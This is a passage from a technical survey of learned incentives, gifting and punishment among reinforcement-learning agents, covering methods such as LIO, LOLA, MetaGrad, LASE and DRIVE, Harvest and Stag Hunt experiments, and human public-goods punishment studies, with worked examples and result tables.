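One optimisation problem therefore sits inside another. Let θ stand for the parameters of the student's policy and φ for those of the incentive function. The student looks for the θ that maximises

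E [Σ γᵗ (environment reward + incentive)]

and the teacher looks for the φ that maximises

J(φ) = E [Σ γᵗ (teacher's environment reward, second episode)] − w Σ γᵗ (incentives given, first episode)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the cost weight. The teacher can't set θ itself. It can only influence the student's update from θ to θ′, so the gradient has two factors and a charge:

∇J = (effect of φ on θ′) × (effect of θ′ on the teacher's reward) − w × (effect of φ on the incentives given)

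The first factor comes from the student's learning rule, because that rule's reward includes the incentives. The teacher estimates the second factor from the second episode by checking which of the student's actions came before high rewards for the teacher.

For example, suppose an extra 1 for pulling the lever would raise the student's probability of pulling by 0.02 at its next update, and a pull is worth 10 to the teacher. The extra payment then brings the teacher an expected 0.2 in the second episode, so the teacher will increase the payment if the charge for the extra 1 is less than 0.2. An extra 1 for staying put would make pulling less likely, so the teacher reduces that payment.

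In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 to the teacher, so each update raises the incentive for cooperating and lowers the incentive for defecting by the same fixed amount. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that two LIO agents will end up cooperating. The proof leaves out any charge for giving incentives, so nothing in it limits how large the payments grow.

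### Influence through payments and through actions

The main earlier method for influencing another learner was LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Researchers call this kind of influence opponent shaping: an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what another agent learns. An ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward given both agents' current policies. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent instead tries to increase its expected reward after the other agent has taken one ordinary learning step:

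V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here η is the other agent's learning rate, and the gradient is with respect to θ₂. The other agent's step depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can steer it by changing its own policy. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, most pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each copying the other's last move. They rewarded cooperation and punished defection through their moves in the game, without payments.

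In the lever game, the teacher's ordinary moves give the student no reward, so Yang and colleagues gave the LOLA teacher an extra action that gives the student a fixed reward. They trained each pair of agents 20 times.

| Teacher | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Policy gradient | Quickly reached a combined reward near the maximum of 9 |
| Two-timescale | Q-learner | Improved, but much more slowly |
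| LOLA with a fixed reward to give | Policy gradient | Found the solution in 2 of 20 runs |
| Policy gradient with a reward to give | Policy gradient | Stayed at the teacher's worst outcome |
| Policy gradient | Policy gradient | The student learned to stay put |

The two-timescale teacher had an easier student because a Q-learner with a small table of values learns fast enough to keep the blocks of episodes short. LOLA was designed to influence other agents through its moves in a game, so its result is better evidence about the fixed reward than about LOLA.

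Another version of LIO dropped the second episode and used the first for both purposes, with a statistical correction for the change in the student's policy. Its teacher earned less and gave the student more reward than necessary. LOLA has a similar disadvantage because it predicts the other agent's update, whereas LIO measures the result afterwards.

### Pullers, winners and cleaners

In the symmetric Escape Room, any agent can pull the lever, leave through the door, and give the others incentives. With two agents, one has to pull the lever, so the best total reward is 9. With three agents, two have to pull it, and the best total is 8. LIO agents came close to both totals. Policy-gradient agents that could also give rewards sometimes found the solution, but their results varied widely between runs.

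The agents all started with the same abilities and split into pullers and winners during training. The winners learned to reward the pullers for pulling and to give almost nothing for other actions. The pullers stopped rewarding the winners. Each incentive is capped at 2, so a puller that receives one finishes at most 1 ahead, while the winner in the two-agent game keeps at least 8.

Cleanup is a harder game on a larger map, with apples on one side and a river on the other. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Waste collects in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. Each episode begins with so much waste that there are no apples. An agent can clear waste with a beam, but only from the river side, which leaves the apples to the other agent.

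In five training runs, pairs of LIO agents picked far more apples than ordinary learners, and almost as many as a single program that controlled both agents to maximise their joint reward. One agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary learners sometimes cleaned the river too, but then competed for the apples.

Yang and colleagues tested which actions the picker rewarded by pairing it with three scripted agents at various points in its training. One cleared waste, one fired the beam but missed, and one only moved about in the river. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the picker gave much larger rewards for clearing waste than for missing. After 40,000, it also rewarded misses. They suggest it may have forgotten the difference because its training partner almost never missed by then. The picker's rewards therefore suited the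 partner it trained with, and a new partner could earn rewards by firing the beam without clearing any waste.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) had less success with LIO in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. They report that it struggled in all four games they tested, including a version of Cleanup in which agents have to walk onto the waste to remove it. They also found it hard to move between games because someone has to set the scale of the incentives by hand for each one. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but the need for tuning is still a drawback, and the cost of incentives has to be tuned too.

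### Why the full price stops the payments

The weight w sets how much of each incentive the teacher counts as a loss. Yang and colleagues set it to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Escape Room and 0.0001 in Cleanup. The largest possible incentive is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the other two games. The lever example shows how a high weight can drive the incentives to zero before either agent has learned what they do. Offering an extra 1 for pulling the lever gains the teacher 0.2 in the next episode. If the student pulls half the time and w is 1, the teacher loses an average of 0.5 by offering the extra 1, so it reduces the incentive. If w is 0.1, it loses only 0.05, so it increases the incentive.

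The payment might still be worthwhile at its full cost, because the student will remain more likely to pull the lever in many later episodes, but LIO counts only the next one. The teacher can also calculate its payments exactly from the first episode on, but must estimate the benefit from a few noisy samples.

In Escape Room, the cost has a weight of 1, but the teacher learns about it more slowly than about the benefit. Yang and colleagues gave the cost term its own optimiser, the procedure that turns a gradient into a change in the network, with a learning rate a tenth of that for the benefit. The optimiser, Adam, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the cost by a constant hardly affects training. The balance between cost and benefit therefore depends more on the two learning rates than on the weight. The teacher still gives up as much reward as the other agent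 receives, but it has time to learn what the incentive achieves.

A reviewer of the LIO paper asked for a systematic study of how the cost weight affects the incentives and the total reward. The reviewer suspected that the agents divide into lever-pullers and winners because paying is expensive, and that a lower cost would make the roles less distinct and reduce the total reward. The published paper calls the weight a sensitive setting and leaves adjusting it during training to future work.

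In LIO, the cost of the teacher's payments is used to train only its incentive function, and its policy learns as if the payments were free. Yang and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to penalise the policy for a decision made by a separate network. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but the policy does affect how much the teacher pays, because the incentive function depends on what the teacher observes, which depends on where the policy has taken it. If the teacher tends to pay more on one route to the door than on another, training does not push its policy toward the cheaper route.

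### A planner that pays in full

In the later version by Yang, Wang and colleagues, called MetaGrad, the agents cannot pay one another. An outside planner gives the incentives and tries to maximise the agents' total environment reward minus everything it spends. With five agents, two of which have to pull the lever, the best result is

3 × 10 − 2 × 1 − 2 × (just over 1) ≈ 26

MetaGrad reached a total of about 26, and about 40 in a game with ten agents and five pullers. For most of the training episodes, the pullers received incentives of just over 1, while the winners' incentives fell to zero. The planner counts its spending as a loss, although the pullers receive the money. If that spending were not subtracted, the first total would be 28.

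During training, MetaGrad still counts the charge for an incentive in the episode when the planner gives it, but counts the benefit in the next episode. To compare MetaGrad with other methods, the researchers subtracted each episode's incentives from that episode's result.

The same planner set taxes in a simulated economy, where it tried to maximise productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. In one run, it quickly raised this score by taxing skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal. Once the agents adjusted to the taxes, they worked less, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. The planner later changed its taxes and productivity recovered. Looking ahead by one update is enough to discover that a payment works, but it can also favour a policy whose harms take longer to appear.

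### When the student ends up worse off

LIO can solve the lever game with a smaller incentive than just over 1. Yang and colleagues report that the student's average reward, including incentives, ended up below the zero it would have got by never moving.

At first, the teacher pays enough to make pulling worthwhile, and the student learns to pull. As it learns, it explores less. Once it pulls nearly every time, the teacher can reduce the payment to, say, 0.6. The student then loses 0.4 on each pull, but it tries staying put so rarely that it may not discover that option is better. The Q-learner described earlier would soon stop pulling, because it keeps a separate estimate of what staying put is worth. A policy-gradient student has only its action probabilities, which change slowly when one action is almost certain.

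This student bears part of the losses from its own teaching, even though the teacher can only give positive rewards. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that when two players choose their payments in equilibrium, neither ends up worse off than without payments. Their proof assumes no-regret learners, so it doesn't cover this student, which keeps losing 0.4 a pull when it could stay put and lose nothing.

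In the prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents learned to cooperate, with a joint reward near −2. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with a plain policy-gradient learner, the plain learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected, with a joint reward near −3. The plain learner cannot reward the LIO agent for cooperating, so the LIO agent has no incentive to cooperate.

The LIO agent gets 0 from the game itself, and the plain learner gets −3. The incentive makes up some or all of the difference, but the cost weight is 0, so nobody pays for it. A LIO agent that had to pay could still make the deal Kolumbus and colleagues describe, in which the defector pays just over 1 and keeps nearly all of the joint gain.

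### Cooperation when the players really pay

*On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, 2022) examines two such agents when every incentive comes out of the giver's own reward. Each player's reward is its payoff from the game, plus the incentives it receives, minus the incentives it gives.

The incentive for defecting always falls to zero. For the payoffs used here, the incentive for cooperating changes at each update in proportion to

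2k − q

where q is the probability that the other player cooperates, and k is the amount by which an extra 1 of incentive would raise that probability at the next update. The first term is the benefit of the extra 1, since the other player's cooperation is worth 2. The second is its expected cost, since the player has to pay it only if the other cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.99, k is 100 times the other player's learning rate.

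| Learning rate | 2k | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.8 | Cooperation and incentives rise and fall in cycles |
| 0.005 | 1.0 | Both cooperate, and the incentive stops at 2.5 |
| 0.006 | 1.2 | Both cooperate, and the incentive rises to the ceiling of 3 |

At a learning rate of 0.004, each player raises its incentive while the other cooperates less than 80% of the time, and lowers it when the other cooperates more. Once the incentive drops below 1, the other player drifts back towards defecting and the cycle starts again. Sun and colleagues prove that two players with identical starting points settle on mutual cooperation if and only if 2k is at least 1.

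The joint gain from cooperation is the same in all three rows, but the students learn at different speeds. This kind of teacher takes only a single update into account, so it counts less of the benefit when the student learns slowly. Paying a slow student can therefore seem unprofitable to the teacher even when it is well worth doing.

In the last two rows, the players continue to pay 2.5 or 3 for something that costs the other player 1. This does no harm because they pay each other the same amount, so each ends up with −1. But the update rule sustains these payments partly by giving credit for making the other player more cooperative, even though that player already cooperates every time. A player that took this limit into account would start to lower its incentive, and the cycles might return. The proof also doesn't cover players that start out differently, or a pair in which only one player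 can pay.

### How much the teacher has to know

A LIO teacher needs the student's policy parameters and learning rule to work out how an incentive will change the student. In most of the experiments, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher this information.

They also tested a decentralised version, in which the teacher builds its own model of the student. After each episode, the teacher estimates the policy parameters that best explain the student's actions. It then simulates an update to this model and uses the result to adjust the incentives. This version solved the symmetric Escape Room with two and three agents, but learned more slowly. The teacher still needs to observe or estimate the student's observations, actions and rewards, and to know that the student is a reinforcement learner. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent that sets incentives sensibly would need this information anyway.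 That is too strong as a general rule, since the teachers in the work on policy teaching learned what a student wanted by making offers and watching the response.

Opponent shaping through actions has faced the same difficulty. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that LOLA has to know how the other agent learns, depends on very noisy gradient estimates, and accounts for only the immediate effect on the other agent's updates. *COLA* (2022) points out that when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner.

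Later methods need less information. One of them, model-free opponent shaping, treats the whole course of the other agent's learning as a task to practise on, and learns from experience how its behaviour affects that agent over many updates. Another, called Advantage Alignment, changes how an agent rates its own actions. In simplified form, with a discount on past steps, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) is

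new rating = own advantage now + constant × (sum of own past advantages) × (other's advantage now)

An advantage is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average. The second term favours actions that also help the other agent if things have gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the other agent if they have gone badly. The agent rewards good treatment and punishes bad treatment through its ordinary moves, so no one has to supply a separate incentive. The method can also handle more than two agents.

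*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for a payment method, which LIO lacks outside the prisoner's dilemma. A teacher pays several students, each working on its own task, and maximises its own reward minus a weighted cost of the payments. This cost includes payments the teacher offers but no student collects. The paper proves that the method converges to a point where no small change in the payments would help, though a larger one might. The guarantee requires that the teacher know each student's task and rewards, and that a student with several equally good policies choose the one that suits the teacher.

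Kong and colleagues' method, LASE, does not use the student's learning rule. A LASE agent gives away a share of its own reward, so the total stays the same. To set the share, it compares how well off it is after another agent's action with how well off it would have expected to be, given its prediction of what that agent would do. It gives more when the outcome is better than expected. In Cleanup, a LASE agent played with one agent that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random, and it gave more to the cleaner than to the apple picker. LASE rewards help already received, without calculating whether the reward will bring more of it.

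A learned payment may also be out of date by the time the student receives it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO produced a high level of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at its original payoffs, but did worse when they multiplied all the payoffs by the same factor. This leaves the game strategically the same but changes how much reward a player gives up by cooperating. If that amount rises from 1 to 10, an incentive of 2 is no longer enough, and a teacher that can give at most 3 can't make up the difference. In tests where rewards changed during training, LIO maintained its performance in a coin-collecting game with four agents but got worse in the other games.

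Their own method, DRIVE, calculates each payment from the agents' rewards, so it grows or shrinks with the payoffs. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The program adds the lowest reply to the first agent's reward and, in a two-player game, subtracts it from the neighbour's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that keeps defecting against a cooperator reports a reward of 0 and receives a reply of −3. This transfers 3 from the defector to the cooperator, leaving the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

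### Incentives that a student cannot refuse

DRIVE works only if the agents follow the procedure. If none of them do, they return to ordinary learning, and mutual defection becomes possible again. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also send false replies to impose undeserved penalties on the others.

A LIO student cannot refuse an incentive, because whatever the teacher gives becomes part of the reward it learns from. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent student might accept some incentives and reject others, depending on how the giver behaves. The student in the lever game ended up pulling the lever at a loss, so it would have done better to refuse every payment, even though each was a positive reward. Four years later, Kong and colleagues still listed the effect of letting agents refuse gifts as an open question.

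Some systems let the recipient respond to an incentive. *MEDIATE* (2024) describes one called MATE, in which an agent that receives an incentive answers with a positive or negative token, depending on how well it is doing overall. The token changes the giver's reward, so giving an incentive to an agent that is doing badly can lower that reward. MATE did better than LIO in several tests, but someone has to choose the size of the token beforehand.

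Yang and colleagues were also concerned about deliberate misuse, because each LIO agent still maximises its own reward. They say it remains unclear how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others, and they suggest looking to research on reward tampering, in which agents interfere with the process that produces rewards. In the meantime, continued exploration should give a student some protection. A student that regularly tries staying put will keep finding that doing so has no penalty, so the teacher will have to keep offering it a reward of more than 1 to pull the lever. However, the student loses reward whenever it explores.

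## Gifts among apple gatherers: three ways of funding the same reward

LIO trains a separate incentive function because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to give away reward. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler arrangement with ten agents. Giving is an action, like moving, and each agent learns by trial and error when to use it. They funded the same gift in three ways, so the game also shows whether it matters that the gift comes out of the giver's own reward.

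### Ten agents with two beams

In the game Harvest, ten agents pick apples for 1,000 steps. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples grow back faster where more remain nearby, and an area with none left stays bare until the episode ends. Any one agent gains by taking the last apple within reach, but all of them lose if everyone does this.

Each agent has two beams with the same range. The tagging beam removes another agent from the game for 25 steps, which reduces competition for the apples. The gifting beam splits a reward of 1 equally among all the other agents in range. Agents see only the area in front of them, and they cannot tell each other apart or see which actions the others choose.

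| Funding rule | Cost of a gift to the giver | Limit on giving | Reward added to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1 | None | None |
| Fixed budget | 0 | 40 gifts per episode | Up to 400 per episode |
| Growing budget | 0 | One gift for every two apples picked | Up to half the value of the apples |

Lupu and Precup compare the fixed budget to subsidies a government gives companies to encourage greener technology, and the growing budget to the influence that comes with wealth. An agent cannot keep any budget that it doesn't give away, and the gifts it receives do not add to its budget.

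Agents without a gifting beam began stripping the apples too quickly at about episode 1,500. Their performance collapsed and did not recover until about episode 3,500. Agents with either budget collapsed just as badly and for just as long. Agents under the transfer rule had only a small dip and reached their best performance at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. All four groups ended up at the same level.

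The average return in these results counts gifts as well as apples. This favours the budget groups, because budgets add reward to the game, but their returns still collapsed. Each result is an average over only four settings of the learning algorithm, with ten test episodes for each.

### What the agents learned from paying

Agents in every group recovered mainly by tagging each other, which kept enough of them out of the game for the apples to grow back. Agents under the transfer rule, where a gift comes out of the giver's own reward, did this much earlier, but that does not necessarily mean the gifts worked as incentives. For most of the collapse, these agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, so they must have been hitting their targets more reliably.

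Lupu and Precup trace this early skill to exploration. At the start of training, the agents choose all their actions at random, so they give whether or not it benefits them. An agent with eight actions would fire the gifting beam about 125 times per episode. Early in training, agents under the transfer rule gave away more than they gathered. A gift takes nothing from the giver if nobody is in range, so Lupu and Precup suggest that the agents learned to tag whoever was in front of them to avoid losing reward through random gifts.

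The learning rule only partly supports this. The agents were Q-learners that stored their estimates in a neural network, and a Q-learner values the next state by its best available action. The risk of being forced to give should therefore not make a crowded state look worse, unless the network wrongly spreads the loss from giving to other actions.

Another of their suggestions fits the transfer rule better. When an agent under this rule tries to give a gift, it loses reward exactly when another agent is in range, so each attempt teaches it how far its beams reach, which it can use for tagging. An agent with a budget gets no such signal, and its gifts fail once the budget is empty, even when others are in range.

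On either explanation, the agents learned from the reward they lost by giving, and it did not matter whether anyone benefited from the gift. Lupu and Precup could have tested this by deducting reward for gifts that never arrived, but they did not.

Lupu and Precup did look for signs that the gifts themselves had an effect. They saved the agents at regular intervals during training and tested them with both beams disabled, so the agents could only move and pick apples. All the groups eventually became greedy and depleted the apples. But between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, agents trained under the transfer rule sometimes left isolated apples alone, and their apples lasted longer. These agents were still giving fairly often then, and Lupu and Precup believe the agents were using gifts to encourage restraint.

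This is suggestive, but tagging could also explain the result. Tagging started earlier, so these agents had trained with fewer competitors in the game, and an agent with fewer competitors has less reason to grab every apple. Lupu and Precup point out that the transfer group also did better than other groups with the same number of agents in play, which suggests that tagging is not the whole explanation.

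A later test found much less benefit. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) tested the transfer rule and the growing budget in 20 runs of a version of Harvest with 12 agents. Both did only slightly better than no gifts, and the agents' performance later declined as they tagged each other more and overpicked the apples. These agents were policy-gradient learners, which can make giving rare as soon as it lowers their reward, so they would have had less forced giving to learn from. Their episodes were also shorter, at 250 steps.

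### Why nobody keeps giving

In the original experiment, giving fell towards zero under all three rules. Agents with budgets still fired the gifting beam occasionally, but only as a way of waiting when they had nothing left to give. What the giver loses cannot fully explain the decline, because an agent giving from a budget gives up only a step that it could have spent picking apples.

The giver also gets too little back. Suppose a gift of 1 leads another agent to leave an apple alone, and three extra apples grow as a result. If all ten agents are equally likely to pick them, the giver can expect only 0.3 in return. The giver gains only if the gift produces more than ten extra apples.

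Most gifts would not do even that, because the beam rewards any agent in range, including one that has just picked every apple in an area. The giver cannot see what the others did or recognise an agent that held back earlier. So whatever the others do, the giver does best by keeping its own reward and accepting any gifts.

Lupu and Precup cite work by Stephens on evolution, which gives two conditions for animals to keep helping each other in the expectation of a return. The animals need many opportunities to help and a way to identify cheats that accept help without returning it. Harvest meets only the first condition. Lupu and Precup note that agents could carry identifying marks, but each agent would then have to learn a different way of treating each of the others, which becomes impractical in a large group.

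Recognising the other agent is not enough to produce cooperation, though. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player has only one partner and can see its last move, but Phan and colleagues found that players ended in mutual defection under both the transfer rule and the growing budget. Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Q-learners that use simulated quantum circuits instead of ordinary neural networks (*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*). Under the transfer rule, the players soon stopped giving and defected. With a budget of ten gifts per 50 rounds, they cooperated for brief periods but did poorly overall.

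Giving a gift in these games is a separate choice that isn't tied to cooperation. The giver would first have to learn to give only after its partner cooperates, and would then face the same delay that stopped ordinary learners from giving rewards in the lever game.

### Gifts in the Stag Hunt

Temporary gifts could still be useful if they move the agents to an outcome that lasts without payment. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a Stag Hunt where hunting alone is dangerous. The table shows the rewards, with the first agent's listed first.

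| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts | 2, 2 | −6, 1 |
| Agent 1 forages | 1, −6 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt, and also for both to forage. Both do better if they hunt together, but an agent should hunt only if its partner is more than 87.5% likely to hunt too. Below that, the risk of losing 6 by hunting alone outweighs the extra 1 from a successful hunt.

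Wang and colleagues let each agent add a gift of 10 to either move, deducted from its own reward. They explain that gifts help by acting as insurance, since a lone hunter that receives one gets 4 instead of −6, which makes hunting less risky. The agents give to each other early in training, learn to hunt together, and then stop giving.

They also prove that these gifts add no new pure equilibrium (one in which every agent makes a definite choice) to any game played once. A gift lowers the giver's reward by 10 whatever its partner does and has no other effect on the giver's reward in that round, so every move is better without a gift than with one. No pure equilibrium can therefore include a gift, and the equilibria without gifts are those of the original game. Repeated games are different because an agent can base its next move on whether it has received a gift.

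The next table shows the percentage of 1,024 training runs in which everyone ended up hunting.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone gives −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone gives −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone gives −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6, three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| −6, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| −6, ten rounds per game | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting alone was most dangerous. The small drop in the safest game could be due to chance, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, about four runs in five ended in foraging. Kölle and colleagues also tested a low-risk Stag Hunt, with gifts of 1 over repeated rounds. Their agents failed to learn to hunt under the transfer rule.

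The insurance explanation is incomplete, because an agent receives the same gifts whether it hunts or forages. Suppose its partner hunts half the time and gives half the time. Without the gifts, hunting would be worth −2 on average and foraging 1. The gifts add 5 to each, for totals of 3 and 6, so foraging is still worth 3 more than hunting.

In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model of learning, the gifts an agent receives therefore do not affect what it learns. The benefit comes entirely from what it gives up to send gifts. The model raises an action's score in proportion to its current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the agent's average reward. Gifts that reduce the giver's reward lower that average, so hunting and foraging without a gift both gain. The action the agent already takes more often tends to gain more.

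For example, suppose two agents each start by hunting 48% of the time, foraging 12%, hunting with a gift 20%, and foraging with a gift 20%. At first, foraging is worth 1.56 more than hunting. But the first update raises the score for hunting by 1.68 and the score for foraging by only 0.61 (before scaling by the learning rate). By the time the agents have almost stopped giving, hunting has become common enough to be the better choice, and both settle on it. In the game without gifts, the same four-to-one preference means hunting 80% of the time, which is below the 87.5% threshold, so both agents would end up foraging. An action that destroyed 10 of the agent's own reward would have the same effect in this model as a gift.

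Gifts could influence the agents in the experiments for a while because the agents were Q-learners, and a Q-learner credits a gift to whatever it was doing when the gift arrived. But the charge could also explain the results. In the two-agent games played once, the success rate with gifts was between 19% and 22% at every level of risk, close to the one-in-four chance that two untrained agents both start out preferring to hunt.

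### Gifts for agents that help

Kong and colleagues' LASE supplies much of what the agents in Harvest lacked, because it rewards each agent for what that agent has just done. The share of its own reward that a LASE agent gives to agent j is

share = (value of the situation − value expected before seeing j's action) / M

where M is the difference in value between j's best and worst possible actions, multiplied by the number of other agents. If the share is negative, the agent gives nothing. It bases its prediction of j's action on an estimate of what j can see.

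Suppose a LASE agent is playing Cleanup with three others. Its situation is worth 10 if agent j cleans the river and 4 if j picks apples. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects 7, and when j cleans, it gives j 3/18 of its reward, or about 17%. If it is 90% sure that j will clean, it expects 9.4 and gives j only about 3% when j does.

By this formula, a completely predictable helper receives nothing. This may be why two LASE agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on cooperating about 93% of the time instead of always. They still did far better than ordinary learners, which ended up defecting in the same game.

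In one run of Cleanup with four LASE agents, a single agent did the cleaning and picked no apples, and the other three gave it more reward than they gave each other. Kong and colleagues measured how equally the agents shared the rewards, on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. LASE scored 0.80, and agents trained to maximise the group's total reward scored 0.50.

They also put one LASE agent in a group with three ordinary learners, and its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. When they replaced the LASE agent with one that maximised the group's total reward, that agent did all the cleaning itself and got no reward. The group's total reward was about the same in both cases, but the LASE agent kept some of it for itself.

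However, a LASE agent cannot learn to stop giving, because the formula sets its gifts. These results show that well-aimed transfers can support cooperation, but not that a self-interested agent would choose to keep making them. The same is true of MATE and DRIVE, two methods in which a fixed procedure determines what the agents exchange. Altmann and colleagues found that these two produced the most cooperation in Harvest with 12 agents. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) develops a counterpart to LASE that gives up some of its own reward to punish harmful actions and punishes less when punishment does not work.

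Agents can also return favours through their ordinary actions. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, have an agent keep a running balance of how much another agent has helped it, minus how much it has helped in return. Its training reward then includes a bonus equal to

balance × (effect of its action on the other agent)

If the balance is 2, an action that helps the other agent by 1 earns a bonus of 2, and the balance falls to 1. If the balance is negative, harming the other agent earns a bonus. These agents led purely self-interested learners to cooperate. The program creates the bonus, so no agent gives up reward to fund it, although doing a favour may lower the helper's own reward. The agent needs to see everyone's actions and rewards, which it can't do in Harvest.

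Payments can last even among ordinary Q-learners if each payment buys a specific act. In *History Matters* (2026), two learners take turns deciding whether to accept a small loss to give the other a large benefit. Without payments, neither ever helps. The paper then gives each learner one unit of money and a contract that requires any learner that accepts a payment to help. After 5,000 training episodes, the learners pay for help and provide it. A learner that doesn't pay goes without help, so it has an immediate reason to pay.

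Agents could also commit, before they play, to sharing their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how much each must give away to make cooperation the better choice. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. If each player keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other, defecting earns it s and cooperating earns it 3(1 − s). The two are equal when s is 3/4, so cooperating earns more if both players give away more than a quarter of their rewards.

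Sharing works here because what a player receives depends on how well the other player does, whereas a gift from the beam in Harvest is the same size no matter what the recipient has done. But the players need a binding agreement, and larger groups may have to share much more. If cooperating gives the rest of the group a total of 3, split equally, three players can each keep up to 3/5 of their rewards. By the same calculation, ten players could each keep at most a quarter.

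## Punishment between learners: who pays to enforce a rule

The apple gatherers stopped giving because they received too little of the benefit their gifts produced. Punishment looks like a less demanding way to protect a shared resource, since the teacher has to act only when a student misbehaves.

### What a punishment costs

The Q-learner at the lever gets 0 for staying put and −1 for pulling. Suppose the teacher can spend 1 to take 3 from it, a common ratio in punishment experiments. After four fines for staying put, the learner prefers the lever. It then stays put only when it explores, about one step in twenty, so the teacher spends about 54 on fines in 1,000 steps. A teacher that instead gave the learner 2 for each pull would spend about 1,650 in the same time.

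The student would end up about 820 ahead with the payments and about 1,100 behind with the fines. A payment moves reward from the teacher to the student, whereas each fine takes 1 from the teacher and 3 from the student and gives it to no one. If the student understood the threat and complied from the first step, neither side would lose anything to fines.

Fines keep affecting the student for longer than payments do after they stop. A student that was paid to move goes back to staying put within seven or eight steps of the last payment. After long training with fines, the student has to stay put 11 times without a fine before it prefers staying put again. This takes about 220 steps because it rarely stays put. If it had stopped exploring, it would never find out that the fines had ended.

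A teacher that is still learning how to punish has a related difficulty. The better its punishment works, the less practice it gets.

### Who should punish the free rider?

When a rule protects a whole group, someone has to give something up to enforce it. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied whether people will do this. They put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so it returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32. If nobody contributed, each kept 20. A player who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

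In half the rounds, players could see each other's contributions and give each other punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

Three punishment points would cut the lone free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. If the other three players give one point each, they pay 1 token each, while a player who gives all three points alone pays 4. If the free rider then starts to contribute, each of the others gains 8 tokens per round, including any who gave no points. Each player therefore does best when the others pay for the punishment, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. If all the players reason this way, nobody punishes, and without the threat of punishment nobody contributes.

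The students punished anyway. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points the player received. In the fixed groups, players who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than average received 6.8 points, which cost them about two thirds of their earnings. In the reshuffled groups, a punisher had about a 13% chance of being grouped with the same target in the next round, so if the target then contributed more, most of the benefit went to other people. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders, and the punishers paid for it out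 of their own earnings.

Some groups first played ten rounds without punishment. Their contributions jumped in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had been punished. These players were responding to the threat, which a trial-and-error learner cannot do.

However, higher contributions do not necessarily mean higher earnings. Each extra token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, so the increase in contributions was worth about 4.7 tokens per player per round in the reshuffled groups and 5.7 in the fixed ones. The net gain is this amount minus the losses from punishment points, including what the punishers paid to assign them.

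### Learners that need a bounty

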